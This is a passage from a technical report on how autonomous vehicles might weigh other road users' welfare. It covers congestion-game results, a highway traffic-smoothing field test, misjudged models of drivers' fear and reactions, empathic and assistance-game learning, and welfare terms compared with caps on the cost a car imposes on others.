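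Inconsiderate behaviour is just as ambiguous. On 6 November 2026, highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 near San Francisco were slowing all lanes so that debris could be cleared. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* describes how a Waymo tried to get past them until several patrol cars blocked its way. A human who did this would seem extremely selfish, but Hogan's explanation, that the software did not understand an unfamiliar situation, is more likely.

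## Is traffic as a whole better off when some vehicles are considerate?

A considerate car can save the driver beside it a few seconds and still leave traffic as a whole no better off. The clearest results are about route choice, because a driver who takes a busy road slows everyone else on it. Traffic theorists model route choice as a game among a huge number of drivers, none of whom has a noticeable effect alone. The game is in equilibrium when no driver can do better by switching routes.

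The standard example has two roads between the same two places. The long road always takes 1 hour. The short road takes $x$ hours, where $x$ is the share of traffic on it, so it takes 0.4 hours if 40% of drivers use it. Since the short road never takes more than an hour, selfish drivers all choose it, and it takes them all an hour. If half of them took the long road instead, they would lose no time, and the other half would get through in 30 minutes.

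A considerate car also counts the delay it causes. The total time drivers spend on the short road is $x \cdot x = x^2$, so adding traffic raises the total at a rate of $2x$. Half of that is the car's own travel time, and the other half is the delay to everyone else. The considerate car therefore compares $2x$ with the long road's travel time of 1, and takes the long road whenever more than half of traffic is on the short one.

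| Share of considerate cars | Selfish drivers' time | Considerate cars' time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | 1 |
| A quarter | 0.75 | 1 | 0.8125 |
| Half | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Three quarters | 0.5 | 0.5 or 1 | 0.75 |

Once half of the cars are considerate, the average trip takes 0.75 hours, which is the best possible, so adding more considerate cars doesn't help. Up to that point, the selfish drivers get all of the benefit. The considerate cars still take an hour, as they would if everyone were selfish, but their passengers can see other people getting there faster.

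The price of anarchy is the total travel time in the worst equilibrium between selfish drivers, divided by the lowest total that any assignment of routes could achieve. Here it is 1/0.75, or 4/3. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) cites a well-known result that 4/3 is also the highest possible value on any network where travel times rise linearly with traffic.

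Papers on routing call these considerate cars "altruistic". The cars weigh everyone's time equally, including their own, so on the social value orientation (SVO) scale they would be prosocial (45°) rather than altruistic (90°).

### Making room for drivers who gain nothing

Brown shows that a mix of selfish and considerate vehicles can do worse than selfish vehicles alone. In a slightly altered version of his example, half of all vehicles are automated and may not use one of three roads.

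| Road | Hours it takes | Who uses it if the automated cars are selfish | Who uses it if they are considerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | nobody | automated cars |
| 2 | $2x$ | automated cars | human drivers |
| 3 (closed to automated cars) | 1 | human drivers | nobody |
| Average time | | 1 | 1.45 |

If the automated cars are selfish, they take road 2. Road 2 then carries half the traffic and takes an hour, the same as road 3, so the human drivers have no reason to leave road 3.

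A considerate car instead counts how much it adds to the total travel time. Traffic on road 2 adds to that total at a rate of $4x$, which is 2 hours when half of all vehicles are there, so the car expects to reduce the total by 0.1 hours by moving to road 1. But as the automated cars leave, road 2 becomes quicker than road 3, and human drivers switch to it until it takes an hour again. In the end, every automated car has moved to road 1 and takes 54 minutes longer, while the human drivers take as long as before.

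Each considerate car mistakenly treats the other drivers' routes as fixed. A merging car with a fixed forecast makes the same mistake when it assumes the driver behind won't brake. In Brown's own version, road 1 takes 2 hours, so the automated cars are indifferent between roads 1 and 2, and the average trip takes 1.5 hours in the worst equilibrium.

Brown measures this harm with the perversity index. It is the total travel time with a mix of vehicles divided by the total if they were all selfish, on whichever network makes this ratio largest. He calculates it for series-parallel networks, which are those that can be built up by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side, starting from single roads. If travel times are polynomials of degree at most $p$ in the amount of traffic, and $s$ is the selfish share, the index is

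$$1 + p\,\min\{s,\; 1-s\}.$$

The harm is therefore greatest when half of the vehicles are considerate. With 5% considerate cars and linear travel times, the total can rise by at most 5%. For steeper travel times, the worst cases are:

| Degree $p$ | Price of anarchy, all selfish | Perversity index, half considerate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 3 |

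The title of Brown's paper is true of these worst cases, but the two columns describe different networks. The first column compares selfish traffic with the optimum, and the second compares mixed traffic with selfish traffic. On a particular network, partial altruism may well improve traffic, as it did with two roads.

The worst cases also involve very steep congestion. Planners widely use a formula from the American Bureau of Public Roads, which Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, give as

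$$t = t_0\left(1 + 0.15\left(\frac{f}{m}\right)^4\right),$$

where $t_0$ is the travel time on the empty road, $f$ the traffic and $m$ the road's capacity. Because $p$ is 4, the table might suggest that considerate cars could triple the total travel time. But at capacity the journey takes 1.15 $t_0$, and extra traffic adds to everyone's total at a rate of 1.75 $t_0$, which is 1.52 times the journey itself. If $\gamma$ is the highest value this ratio can reach, Brown's general bound is $(1+\gamma)/2$. On a network where no road could fill beyond its capacity, considerate cars could therefore raise the total by at most 26%. That would still be a serious loss, but it is an upper limit rather than a forecast.

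### Who may use which road

Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, prove that on the same class of networks, raising the share of considerate vehicles never increases total travel time. Their theorem is compatible with the 2020 result, despite appearing to contradict it, because it adds two assumptions. Every vehicle must be allowed to use every route open to any vehicle, and every physically possible route must be open.

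The three-road example violates the first assumption, and Hill and Brown include a version of the example to show why they need that assumption. If the automated cars could use road 3, they would take it instead of road 1, since an extra car on road 3 delays nobody. The average would stay at 1 hour until more than half of all vehicles were considerate, and then it would fall.

A banned turn is enough to violate the second assumption. In another of Hill and Brown's examples, vehicles that enter by one road are not allowed to leave by a certain other road. When all the vehicles are selfish, each journey takes 2 units of time. When half of them become considerate, those vehicles move to a separate road that takes 3 units, while the selfish ones change routes and still take 2.

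Cities have bus lanes, banned turns and streets closed to some vehicles. Their street grids also aren't series-parallel, and Hill and Brown note that considerate vehicles can increase congestion on networks that aren't. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover most real cities, but that alone doesn't mean considerate cars would do harm there.

Yi and Wei analyze what happens on a given network rather than in the worst case. Considerate cars never make traffic worse if every route passes through the same junctions in the same order, so that drivers choose only between parallel roads from one junction to the next. They make no difference if all routes take equally long when empty and congestion delay grows with the same power of traffic on every road. Counting the delay to others then multiplies the congestion delay on every route by the same factor, so considerate and selfish cars rank the routes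 identically. For considerate routing to make a difference, some route must be slower when empty but less prone to congestion.

Yi and Wei also give a condition under which the first few considerate cars increase total travel time. In their example, the total rises until considerate cars make up about 5% of traffic. Solving the example with the travel times they list gives an increase of only about 0.1% at the peak. With a different travel time on one of the roads, considerate cars reduced the total instead.

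Yi and Wei prove that, if travel times are convex functions of traffic, a company that controls all the considerate cars reaches the same equilibrium as considerate cars that choose separately. Central control therefore doesn't avoid the harm in that case. In their model, the company and the human drivers choose routes at the same time, so the company, like the separate cars, takes the human drivers' routes as given. A company that committed to its routes first, and correctly predicted how people would respond, would never have to do worse than selfish cars, because it could send its cars where selfish cars would have gone. In the three-road example, it would leave them on road 2.

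All these models assume that each vehicle is negligibly small. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, study games in which each player is large enough to affect the others noticeably. Every player minimises their own cost plus α times everyone else's, so α plays the part of λ. If travel times are linear and all players are equally altruistic, the price of anarchy is

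$$\frac{5 + 4\alpha}{2 + \alpha},$$

which rises from 2.5 when everyone is selfish to 3 when everyone gives all costs equal weight. An altruistic player may refuse to switch to a better route because the switch would inconvenience others, so the group can get stuck in a bad arrangement that no single player can improve.

The same reluctance also makes good arrangements more stable. Chen and colleagues find that total travel time in the best equilibrium is at most $2/(1+\alpha)$ times the optimum, a bound that falls from 2 to 1 as altruism, $\alpha$, rises from 0 to 1. When every player chooses one road from the same set, even the worst equilibrium improves. Whether altruism helps therefore also depends on whether the players can reach the better equilibrium.

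### Simulated roads and learning cars

*Altruistic Autonomy* (Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues, 2018) simulates traffic that can jam. In the model, travel time on a road stays constant at any flow up to the road's maximum, but when too many cars are on the road, they slow down and fewer get through. Altruism is defined as patience rather than as a weight on other people's time. Users of automated cars accept any route that takes up to κ times as long as the quickest one, and a planner assigns their routes.

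The simplest test has two residential roads, which take about 90 and 226 seconds when traffic flows freely. Every minute 36 cars set out, half of them automated, with κ = 2.5, just enough for the planner to be able to use the long road. Dividing the simulated totals by the flow of cars gives these average journeys:

| Outcome | Average journey |
|---|---|
| A bad selfish equilibrium, both roads jammed | 495 s |
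| The best selfish equilibrium | 226 s |
| The best equilibrium with altruistic automated cars | 114 s |

In the best selfish equilibrium, drivers crowd onto the short road until it takes as long as the long one, so every trip takes 226 seconds. The planner can keep the short road moving by sending a few automated cars the long way, which takes them no longer than their trip in the selfish equilibrium.

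The paper's headline figure, a fourfold reduction, compares the first row with the last. About half of that comes from moving to a better selfish equilibrium, which requires coordination but no altruism. Coordination accounted for even more in a second simulation with four roads, where moving from the bad selfish equilibrium to the best one cut total travel time by two thirds. Altruism cut another 14% when automated cars accepted journeys 25% longer than the quickest, and 16% when they accepted journeys 50% longer. Bıyık and colleagues leave open how a planner could move real traffic from one equilibrium to another.

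Another difficulty is that selfish cars may fail to learn the best route even when it is best for them too. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) trained ten automated cars on a toy network with twelve human drivers. The cars chose between a short route with a yield sign and a slightly longer one with priority. The short route was best for each driver and for the group, but selfish learning programs often failed to settle on it. After training, trips averaged 62 to 66 seconds for the automated cars and 62 to 70 for the humans. When the reward also included the delay each car caused, the averages fell to 57 to 60 seconds for the automated cars and 51 to 52 for the humans.

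These cars gave up nothing for others, because the selfish choice and the considerate choice were the same. The added term helped them learn. The human drivers in the toy network never changed their routes in response to the automated cars, so the harm in Brown's example could not occur there.

Oddly, the formula also passes each change in another driver's travel time through the hyperbolic tangent function, which levels off near 1. If times are in seconds, delaying someone by three seconds counts almost as much as delaying them by three minutes, so the term comes closer to counting how many drivers a car delays than to adding up how long they wait.

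Psarou and colleagues repeated the test on a map of the real town of Saint-Arnoult, where the selfish outcome differs from the best overall outcome. With 111 travellers, ten of them in automated cars, total travel time fell from 27,494 to 27,489 seconds when the automated cars counted the delay to everyone. That is a twentieth of a second per traveller, well within the variation between runs. In total, the automated cars saved about 7 seconds and the other travellers lost about 2. The paper presents this as a benefit to the system, but the difference is too small to support that. Ten cars and 300 days of training may also be too few to show what counting everyone's delay can do.

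### Smoother traffic on a real highway

Cars can also help the traffic behind them without changing route. On a crowded highway, one driver's tap on the brakes can grow into a stop-and-go wave as each driver behind brakes a little harder than the one ahead. Suppose the car in front alternates between standing still for 10 seconds and driving at 20 metres per second for 10 seconds. A driver who follows at a steady 10 metres per second covers the same distance in the same time without burning fuel on restarts, and the cars behind can drive steadily too. But the steady driver needs 100 metres of free road each time the car in front stops, and other drivers may cut into a gap that long.

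In November 2022, researchers tried this on Interstate 24 near Nashville. CIRCLES, a consortium of four universities, worked with Nissan and the state's transport department to run 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues for five days, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*. A person steered each car while software controlled its speed. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) calls this the largest field test of automated vehicles aimed at smoothing traffic.

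According to *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles*, the CIRCLES project aimed to save fuel by smoothing out traffic waves and to get more cars through bottlenecks. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the team tested several controllers during the morning rush hours, some derived from mathematical models of traffic and others from AI methods. One of the AI controllers, described in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), learned from recordings of real driving and also used information about traffic further ahead.

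The learned controllers' objective appears to have covered more than their own car. *Scaling RL for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a post by the Berkeley part of the team, describes a reward that balanced energy efficiency, throughput and safety. *How 100 Self-Driving Cars Tamed Traffic Jams Using Reinforcement Learning*, another second-hand account, adds that the program optimised overall fuel efficiency, not just the controlled car's. If so, the reward contained a welfare term for fuel, but these accounts don't make clear how much weight the following cars had or whether their drivers' time counted separately.

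Almost 300 roadside cameras recorded the traffic. The researchers used variation in speed and acceleration to gauge the strength of the waves, and *Scaling RL for Traffic Smoothing* reports notable reductions in both. Cameras can't measure fuel use, so researchers have to estimate it from each car's movements. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) tests energy models of this kind against real vehicles on a chassis dynamometer, a sort of treadmill for cars.

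*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), another summary of the Berkeley post, reports energy savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars. That would be a large benefit from so few vehicles on a highway that carries more than 150,000 a day. But the figure covers only traffic near those cars, and conditions vary from one morning to the next for many other reasons. Saving fuel also doesn't necessarily save time. In the example with invented numbers, the steady driver arrives no earlier than the one who keeps stopping.

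*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) estimates how far emissions would fall if traffic on the same highway were smoother. It runs virtual vehicles through speeds recorded during nine weeks of weekday rush hours in 2024 and calculates their emissions. The recordings cover far more days than the 2022 test, but this method cannot show whether controlled cars could make traffic that smooth.

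Smoothing may not require a considerate objective. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes a single Toyota RAV4 that drove the same highway during the test week, using a controller based on a mathematical model of traffic, and presents evidence that it locally dissipated a stop-and-go wave. Braking and accelerating less saves fuel for the car itself as well as for the cars behind, so a controller that gave enough weight to its own car's fuel use would do some smoothing even if it ignored other drivers. To measure what the wider objective added, researchers would have to compare it on the same road with a controller that minimised only its own car's fuel use.

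## What happens when the robot misjudges what people want?

A welfare term scores how well another person fares according to the robot's model of that person, and the model may be wrong. Its cost function may leave out something the person minds, such as fear. It may predict a reaction that the person doesn't have. Or the designers may have assumed that other people share the robot's objective.

### A cost function without fear

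Suppose a car on a ramp can merge in three ways, and its model of the approaching driver counts only lost time. The driver also minds being frightened. With invented numbers:

| Plan | Car's own cost | Driver's lost time | Driver's fear | Total in the car's model at λ = 0.5 | At λ = 2 | At λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter gently, large gap | 2 | 3 | 0 | **3.5** | 8 | 20 |
| Accelerate hard, enter close | 4 | 1 | 6 | 4.5 | **6** | 10 |
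| Merge behind | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | **9** |

At λ = 0.5, the car enters gently and the driver loses 3 units. At λ = 2, it accelerates hard to save the driver 2 units of time, but the driver's actual loss rises to 7 units. The passenger also gets a rougher ride, so the higher weight makes everyone worse off. λ must exceed 5 before the car merges behind the driver and causes no loss. If the model included fear, the car would never enter close to the driver at any value of λ.

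This is consistent with the earlier proof that a higher weight never leads an exact planner to a plan with a higher imposed cost. The proof concerns the cost in the model, which falls here.

Driving research often uses limited models of what people want. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021) inferred the human reward from a single driver's demonstrations, as Sadigh did in her thesis. A penalty for closeness would not fully account for fear, which also depends on what a driver expects to happen next.

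*Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026) describes a simulated driver whose arousal rises with the likelihood of a collision. Arousal rose when another vehicle moved sideways towards the driver, even if that vehicle behaved properly, and it rose faster if the vehicle did not. In a second scenario, the other vehicle braked when the driver expected it to, and arousal stayed negligible. A planner could add predicted arousal to the driver's cost, though researchers would first have to check it against real drivers' fear.

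Finding out whether a robot has misjudged what people want requires asking them. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) complain that most teams judge their controllers by measures such as speed and safety margins, usually without any human drivers. They had people in a driving simulator merge with a car that used the controller of Sadigh and colleagues, and compared these merges with merges between two human drivers. They measured merging success, perceived safety, workload and opinions of the other car's driving, and report that using all these measures together revealed critical differences in the drivers' experience. Other researchers measure heart rate, or give participants a joystick to record how safe they feel from moment to moment.

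### Drivers who don't give the best response

Even a correct cost function is of limited use if the planner predicts the wrong reaction. In the first ramp-car example, entering ahead cost the car 1 and the driver 6, while entering behind cost the car 4 and the driver nothing. A planner that predicts the driver's best response gives braking a probability of 1, so the car enters ahead unless λ is above 0.5.

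Now suppose that 2% of drivers are looking at their phones and won't brake, and that a crash costs each party 100. The car's expected cost of entering ahead rises from 1 to 3, and the driver's from 6 to 7.88. The car should merge behind if λ is above about 0.13, but a car with λ = 0.4 that assumes drivers always choose their best response still enters ahead.

The 2025 survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* notes that drivers often form wrong expectations about one another and choose badly as a result. One remedy it covers is an equilibrium in which drivers are more likely to choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones.

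Newer models of human drivers also make mistakes. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) tests whether two language models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, merge as people do. Like people, both were more likely to go first when they were on course to be further ahead at the merge point. But for a given projected lead, people with a greater speed advantage were less likely to go first, and neither language model reproduced this. With o3, both vehicles adjusted to resolve the conflict in 94.5% of merges, which doesn't match human behaviour either.

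Instead of relying on one model for everyone, a car can test the driver in front of it. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, describes a planner that adds a reward for information:

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R}\; R_R\big(x, u_R, u_H^*(u_R)\big) + \eta\,\big(H(b) - \mathbb{E}[H(b')]\big).$$

Here $b$ is the planner's belief about the driver's style, $b'$ is its belief after seeing the driver's reaction, $H$ measures uncertainty and η is a weight. The car nudges towards the driver's lane to learn the driver's style, since an attentive driver will brake and a distracted one will carry on. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* reports that nudging significantly outperforms passive observation.

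When the car edges into a driver's lane to test whether the driver is attentive, an attentive driver has to brake. The formula rewards the car for what it learns but doesn't penalise it for making the driver brake. A welfare term would add that penalty and favour gentler tests, at least if it counted how unpleasant it is to have a car edge into one's lane.

Some recent merging systems estimate drivers' habits during the manoeuvre. In a simulation in *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the car sped up to test an aggressive driver, revised its estimate of that driver's style, and merged ahead of a more conservative driver further back. *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* includes trials with small-scale vehicles in which a person made one vehicle yield by increasing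 its following distance, so that vehicle did not follow the formula in the planner's model. The system handled the mismatch, but each method was tested in only 12 trials. In both cases the car used its estimate mainly to find someone who would let it in, rather than to learn what that person minds.

### Assuming that others want what the robot wants

A robot that knows nothing about another agent could imagine being in that agent's place. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) develops a version of this idea, loosely inspired by the golden rule. It starts from deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns $Q(s, a)$, the total reward a robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well from then on.

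Their method, Empathic DQN, adds a second network that chooses the robot's actions. After each step, the program constructs an imaginary state $s^{\text{emp}}$ in which the robot and the other agent have swapped places. The first network estimates how well the robot would do there. The second network then learns to predict

$$y^{\text{emp}} = \beta\, y + (1-\beta)\,\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s^{\text{emp}}, a'),$$

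where $y$ is the value of the robot's action to itself, γ discounts later rewards and β is the robot's selfishness. In this report's notation, λ is $(1-\beta)/\beta$, so β = 0.5 gives both agents equal weight and β = 0.25 gives the other agent three times the robot's weight.

Bussmann and colleagues tried the method in two small gridworlds. In one, a robot shared a room with a cat that wandered at random. The robot earned a point for every step it stayed in operation, up to 500. When the two collided, whichever had been above or to the right harmed the other. The more selfish robots harmed the cat more often, which removed the only danger in the room and made survival easier. The less selfish ones learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat.

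In the other gridworld, a robot and a human collected nine batteries. Each collector's first battery was worth 1 point, and each later one was worth 0.1 less than the one before, so a robot that took most of them gained little from the last few. The split was most equal at β = 0.5. At β = 0.25, the robot got fewer batteries than the human.

Both tests suit the method because the other agent shares the robot's interests. A collision is bad for both the cat and the robot, and the human values batteries the same way the robot does. Bussmann and colleagues point out that this assumption can easily fail. For example, a robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, but a cat would not.

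A similar mistake could occur on a highway. A car that reacts within a tenth of a second might accept a half-second gap. If it assumed that the driver behind was like itself, it would estimate that merging that close does the driver no harm. Raising λ would not help, because it would only multiply an estimated loss of zero.

The method also needs hand-written code to swap the agents, and in the experiments the program had access to the cat's position even when the robot could not see it. Bussmann and colleagues suggest projecting only some kinds of reward, since physical harm is bad for almost any agent while tastes differ. They propose a "silver rule", which would project only negative rewards. They also suggest letting the other agent signal when empathy has failed, usually after the mistake, as drivers do with a horn.

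### Steering people towards a better score

A planner that predicts reactions can lower a driver's cost in its model by changing the driver's circumstances or by changing what the driver does:

$$\frac{dC_H}{du_R} = \frac{\partial C_H}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial C_H}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}.$$

The product is the part that comes from influencing the driver. If the driver already chooses the action that minimises $C_H$, a small change in that action has almost no effect on $C_H$, so the product is zero. The planner then has no reason to influence the driver's choice as a way of lowering $C_H$. It does have a reason when the driver's choice doesn't minimise the planner's estimate of that cost, either because the driver is choosing badly or because the estimate is wrong.

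Dragan describes a robot that hands objects to people, who tend to grasp them in whatever way is comfortable at that moment, even if they will have to twist their arm to put the object down. The robot therefore holds the object so that the most comfortable grasp will also be a good one later. Its objective is to reduce the person's physical strain, which it does by influencing how they grasp the object.

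If the welfare score is wrong, the same mechanism can do harm. Suppose a car's welfare term penalises only closeness to the driver behind, while a separate model, learned from data, predicts how that driver reacts. If the car drives steadily, the driver follows at a distance that counts as 3 units of closeness. If the car weaves a little, the driver drops back and closeness falls to 1, but the driver becomes anxious, a loss of 5 that the welfare term omits. Weaving also lowers the car's own score by 1. When λ, the weight on the welfare term, exceeds 0.5, weaving scores better than driving steadily, even though it doubles the driver's actual loss from 3 to 6.

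This risk is greater when designers deliberately leave things out of the welfare term, such as other drivers' destinations.

Experiments have demonstrated part of this argument. Besides the planner that slowed people down, Sadigh and colleagues report one that blocks two lanes to move a driver into a third. Dragan reports that in their simulator study, people reacted in ways that gave the car a significantly higher reward than it got when it treated them as obstacles. The handover robot shows that a robot with a person's welfare in its objective will steer that person. None of these experiments combined steering with a mistaken welfare term, so the harmful case is still an argument rather than an experimental result.

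Some designers now make influence an explicit aim. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) combines probing with a term meant to steer drivers "toward safer outcomes". This term compares the car's predicted motion with target patterns the designers consider safe and cooperative. The planner tracks what the other driver may intend, such as yielding, and how they may do it, such as slowing gradually or braking suddenly. In simulated merges and intersections, the planner succeeded more often and finished sooner than existing methods.

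Success and speed mainly measure how well the car did. The objective has no term for the other driver's cost, but the planner limits risk by capping the average cost of the worst simulated futures. With 100 futures and a setting of 5%, for example, the worst five must average below a fixed threshold. This guards against rare disasters that an ordinary average would hide. Chakravarty and colleagues describe the limit as keeping the car's probing within human risk tolerance, but the designers set the threshold in advance, so it reflects what people tolerate only if someone has measured that.

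### Staying uncertain about what people want

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes that a robot should treat its model of a person as uncertain. It defines a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. Only the human knows θ, which describes what the human wants. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible values of θ and updates it as the human acts.

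Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human acts as if alone, but in the game the human has a reason to teach the robot. In an example from the paper, a human makes two items, any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, the human would make two staples, for a reward of 1.02. But a robot that starts out considering every value of a paperclip from 0 to 1 equally likely, with a staple worth the remainder, would conclude that the human strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the human values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 by making one of each and gains 4.1 from the robot's better choice.

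A driver passing a ramp has neither the time nor a reason to teach the car what they want. The driver doesn't share the car's reward, may not realise that the car is learning, and will probably never meet it again. Suppose 30% of drivers strongly dislike close merges, and such a driver is twice as likely as others to ease off when a car appears on the ramp. After seeing a driver ease off once, the car should raise its estimate that this driver dislikes close merges from 30% to 46%. Ten independent signals like this would raise it above 99%, but the car would reach the end of the ramp long before seeing that many.

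Research on assistance games mostly concerns longer relationships. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that earlier studies typically used small gridworlds with around ten possible goals or fewer, and scales to about $10^{400}$ possible goals, still with one human and one assistant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) covers repeated interaction. Its algorithms guarantee that, over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 63% of what the best fixed joint policy would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Because the guarantee applies to an average over many rounds, it provides little information about a single merge.

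But uncertainty can be useful even when there is no time to learn. In the example with the frightened driver, suppose the car assigns a 20% probability to a close merge causing the driver 6 units of fear, and 80% to it causing none. The driver's expected welfare loss is then 2.2 instead of 1, so the car doesn't enter close at any λ. It enters gently when λ is below about 2.3 and merges behind when λ is higher. The designers can get the 20% from surveys or simulator studies of many drivers, so the car does not have to work it out on the ramp. The method of Alamdari and colleagues, which averages over possible value functions, has the same advantage.

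However, the robot cannot learn from observation that fear matters unless someone has included fear in at least one of the possible reward functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also treat people's preferences (θ) as fixed, so their game cannot represent a robot that gradually changes what people want.

### Protecting people's options

Another approach avoids guessing people's goals and tries to keep their options open. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained helpers to maximise the "choice" of another agent, the leader. In its simplest form, choice is the number of states that the leader can reach within $n$ steps. A second version also takes account of how likely the leader is to reach each state, and a third looks only at how varied the leader's next action is:

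$$IC(s) = -\sum_a \pi_L(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi_L(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_L(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the leader takes action $a$ in state $s$.

In a gridworld, a helper that looked far enough ahead learned to hold a door open for the leader by standing on a switch. In a second layout, the leader's goal was at the end of a dead-end corridor. A helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because the leader would have fewer options inside, and this kept the leader from its goal. Looking further ahead prevented this.

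The third version worked well in two larger tests. In a foraging game that required two agents to cooperate, the helper did about as well as one trained directly on the leader's reward, and in a game of tag it did better. But the team calculated the helper's reward using the leader's actual policy, and a robot does not have a stranger's policy.

The formula also counts a person's indecision as freedom to choose. A driver who will hold their speed with 95% probability and brake otherwise has a score of 0.20. If a car cuts in at a distance that makes holding speed and braking equally likely, the score rises to 0.69, even though the driver's options have become worse.

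Alamdari and colleagues suggest that designers instead list the things people may want to do, with a probability for each, and reward the robot for leaving people able to start them. In a kitchen, the list could include using the oven. Designers need to know more for this than for counting states, but the robot gets no credit for preserving options nobody wants. On a highway, the reward would still not account for fear, since a driver who has been frightened can change lanes or take an exit just as well as before.

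### When helping one person restricts another

Even if a robot protects one person's options successfully, it may reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied assistants that serve one user while a bystander is present. They measure each person's empowerment as

$$E = I(A_{0:H-1};\, S_H \mid S_0),$$

the mutual information between the person's next $H$ actions and the state that follows. It is zero if the same thing happens whatever the person does, and higher the more their actions affect the result. The team used $H$ = 3.

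They generated 400 layouts on a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. In each, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. An assistant counts as disempowering the bystander if it leaves them with less empowerment than an assistant that acts at random. This happened in the following shares of layouts:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
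|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. In the last row, goal-inferring assistants repeatedly froze the bystander near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise, whereas the other objective already allowed for a bystander who moves at random.

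The percentages depend on the baseline. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left the box in place because freeing the bystander would not help the user. An assistant that moves boxes at random sometimes frees the bystander by luck, so the trained assistant does harm relative to that baseline, though it would have done none relative to having no assistant.

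Yang and colleagues also tried an objective that added the bystander's empowerment to the user's with equal weight, which is a welfare term with λ = 1. They tested it on 110 layouts. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, and the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and had no significant effect in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. They note that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise, so a designer who protects options instead of inferring goals still has to choose a weight.

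## Do rules, constraints or imitation work better than an added term?

A welfare term makes a robot weigh what others lose against what it gains. Designers can instead limit how much the robot may impose on others, give it rules of conduct, have it copy human drivers, or penalise it for changing its surroundings.

| Method | What the robot needs to know | What the method guarantees | How it fails |
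|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on imposed cost | What others lose, and how much is too much | No plan above the cap, if the robot's model is right | Ignores costs below the cap, and may rule out every plan |
| Rules of conduct | Positions, speeds and right of way | No collisions, if everyone complies | Permits safe but rude driving |
| Imitation | What human drivers do | Nothing | Copies bad habits and coincidences |
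| Side-effect penalty | What the robot could still do afterwards | No reason to meddle, in a fully predictable world | Ignores losses the robot doesn't share |

### A cap instead of a price

With a cap, the planner minimises its own cost among the plans that impose no more than a fixed amount on someone else:

$$\min_u\; C_{\text{self}}(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(u) \le I_{\max}.$$

In the merging example, cutting in close has a cost of 2 for the car and imposes a cost of 5 on others. Leaving a large gap has costs of 3 and 1, and merging behind has costs of 6 and 0. A car with λ = 0.2 cuts in close, because 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 3 is less than 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.2. Capping the imposed cost at 1 rules out cutting in, however much the car would gain by it, so the car leaves a large gap instead.

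The standard way to solve such a problem turns the cap back into a price. The planner minimises $C_{\text{self}} + \lambda\,(I - I_{\max})$, which has the same form as an objective with a welfare term, but λ is now a result of the calculation. It is called the Lagrange multiplier of the cap. It is zero if the selfish plan already respects the cap, and otherwise it is as high as it must be to make the car comply. Suppose a second car is in more of a hurry, so that leaving a large gap costs it 7 and merging behind costs it 10:

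| | Unhurried car | Hurried car |
|---|---|---|
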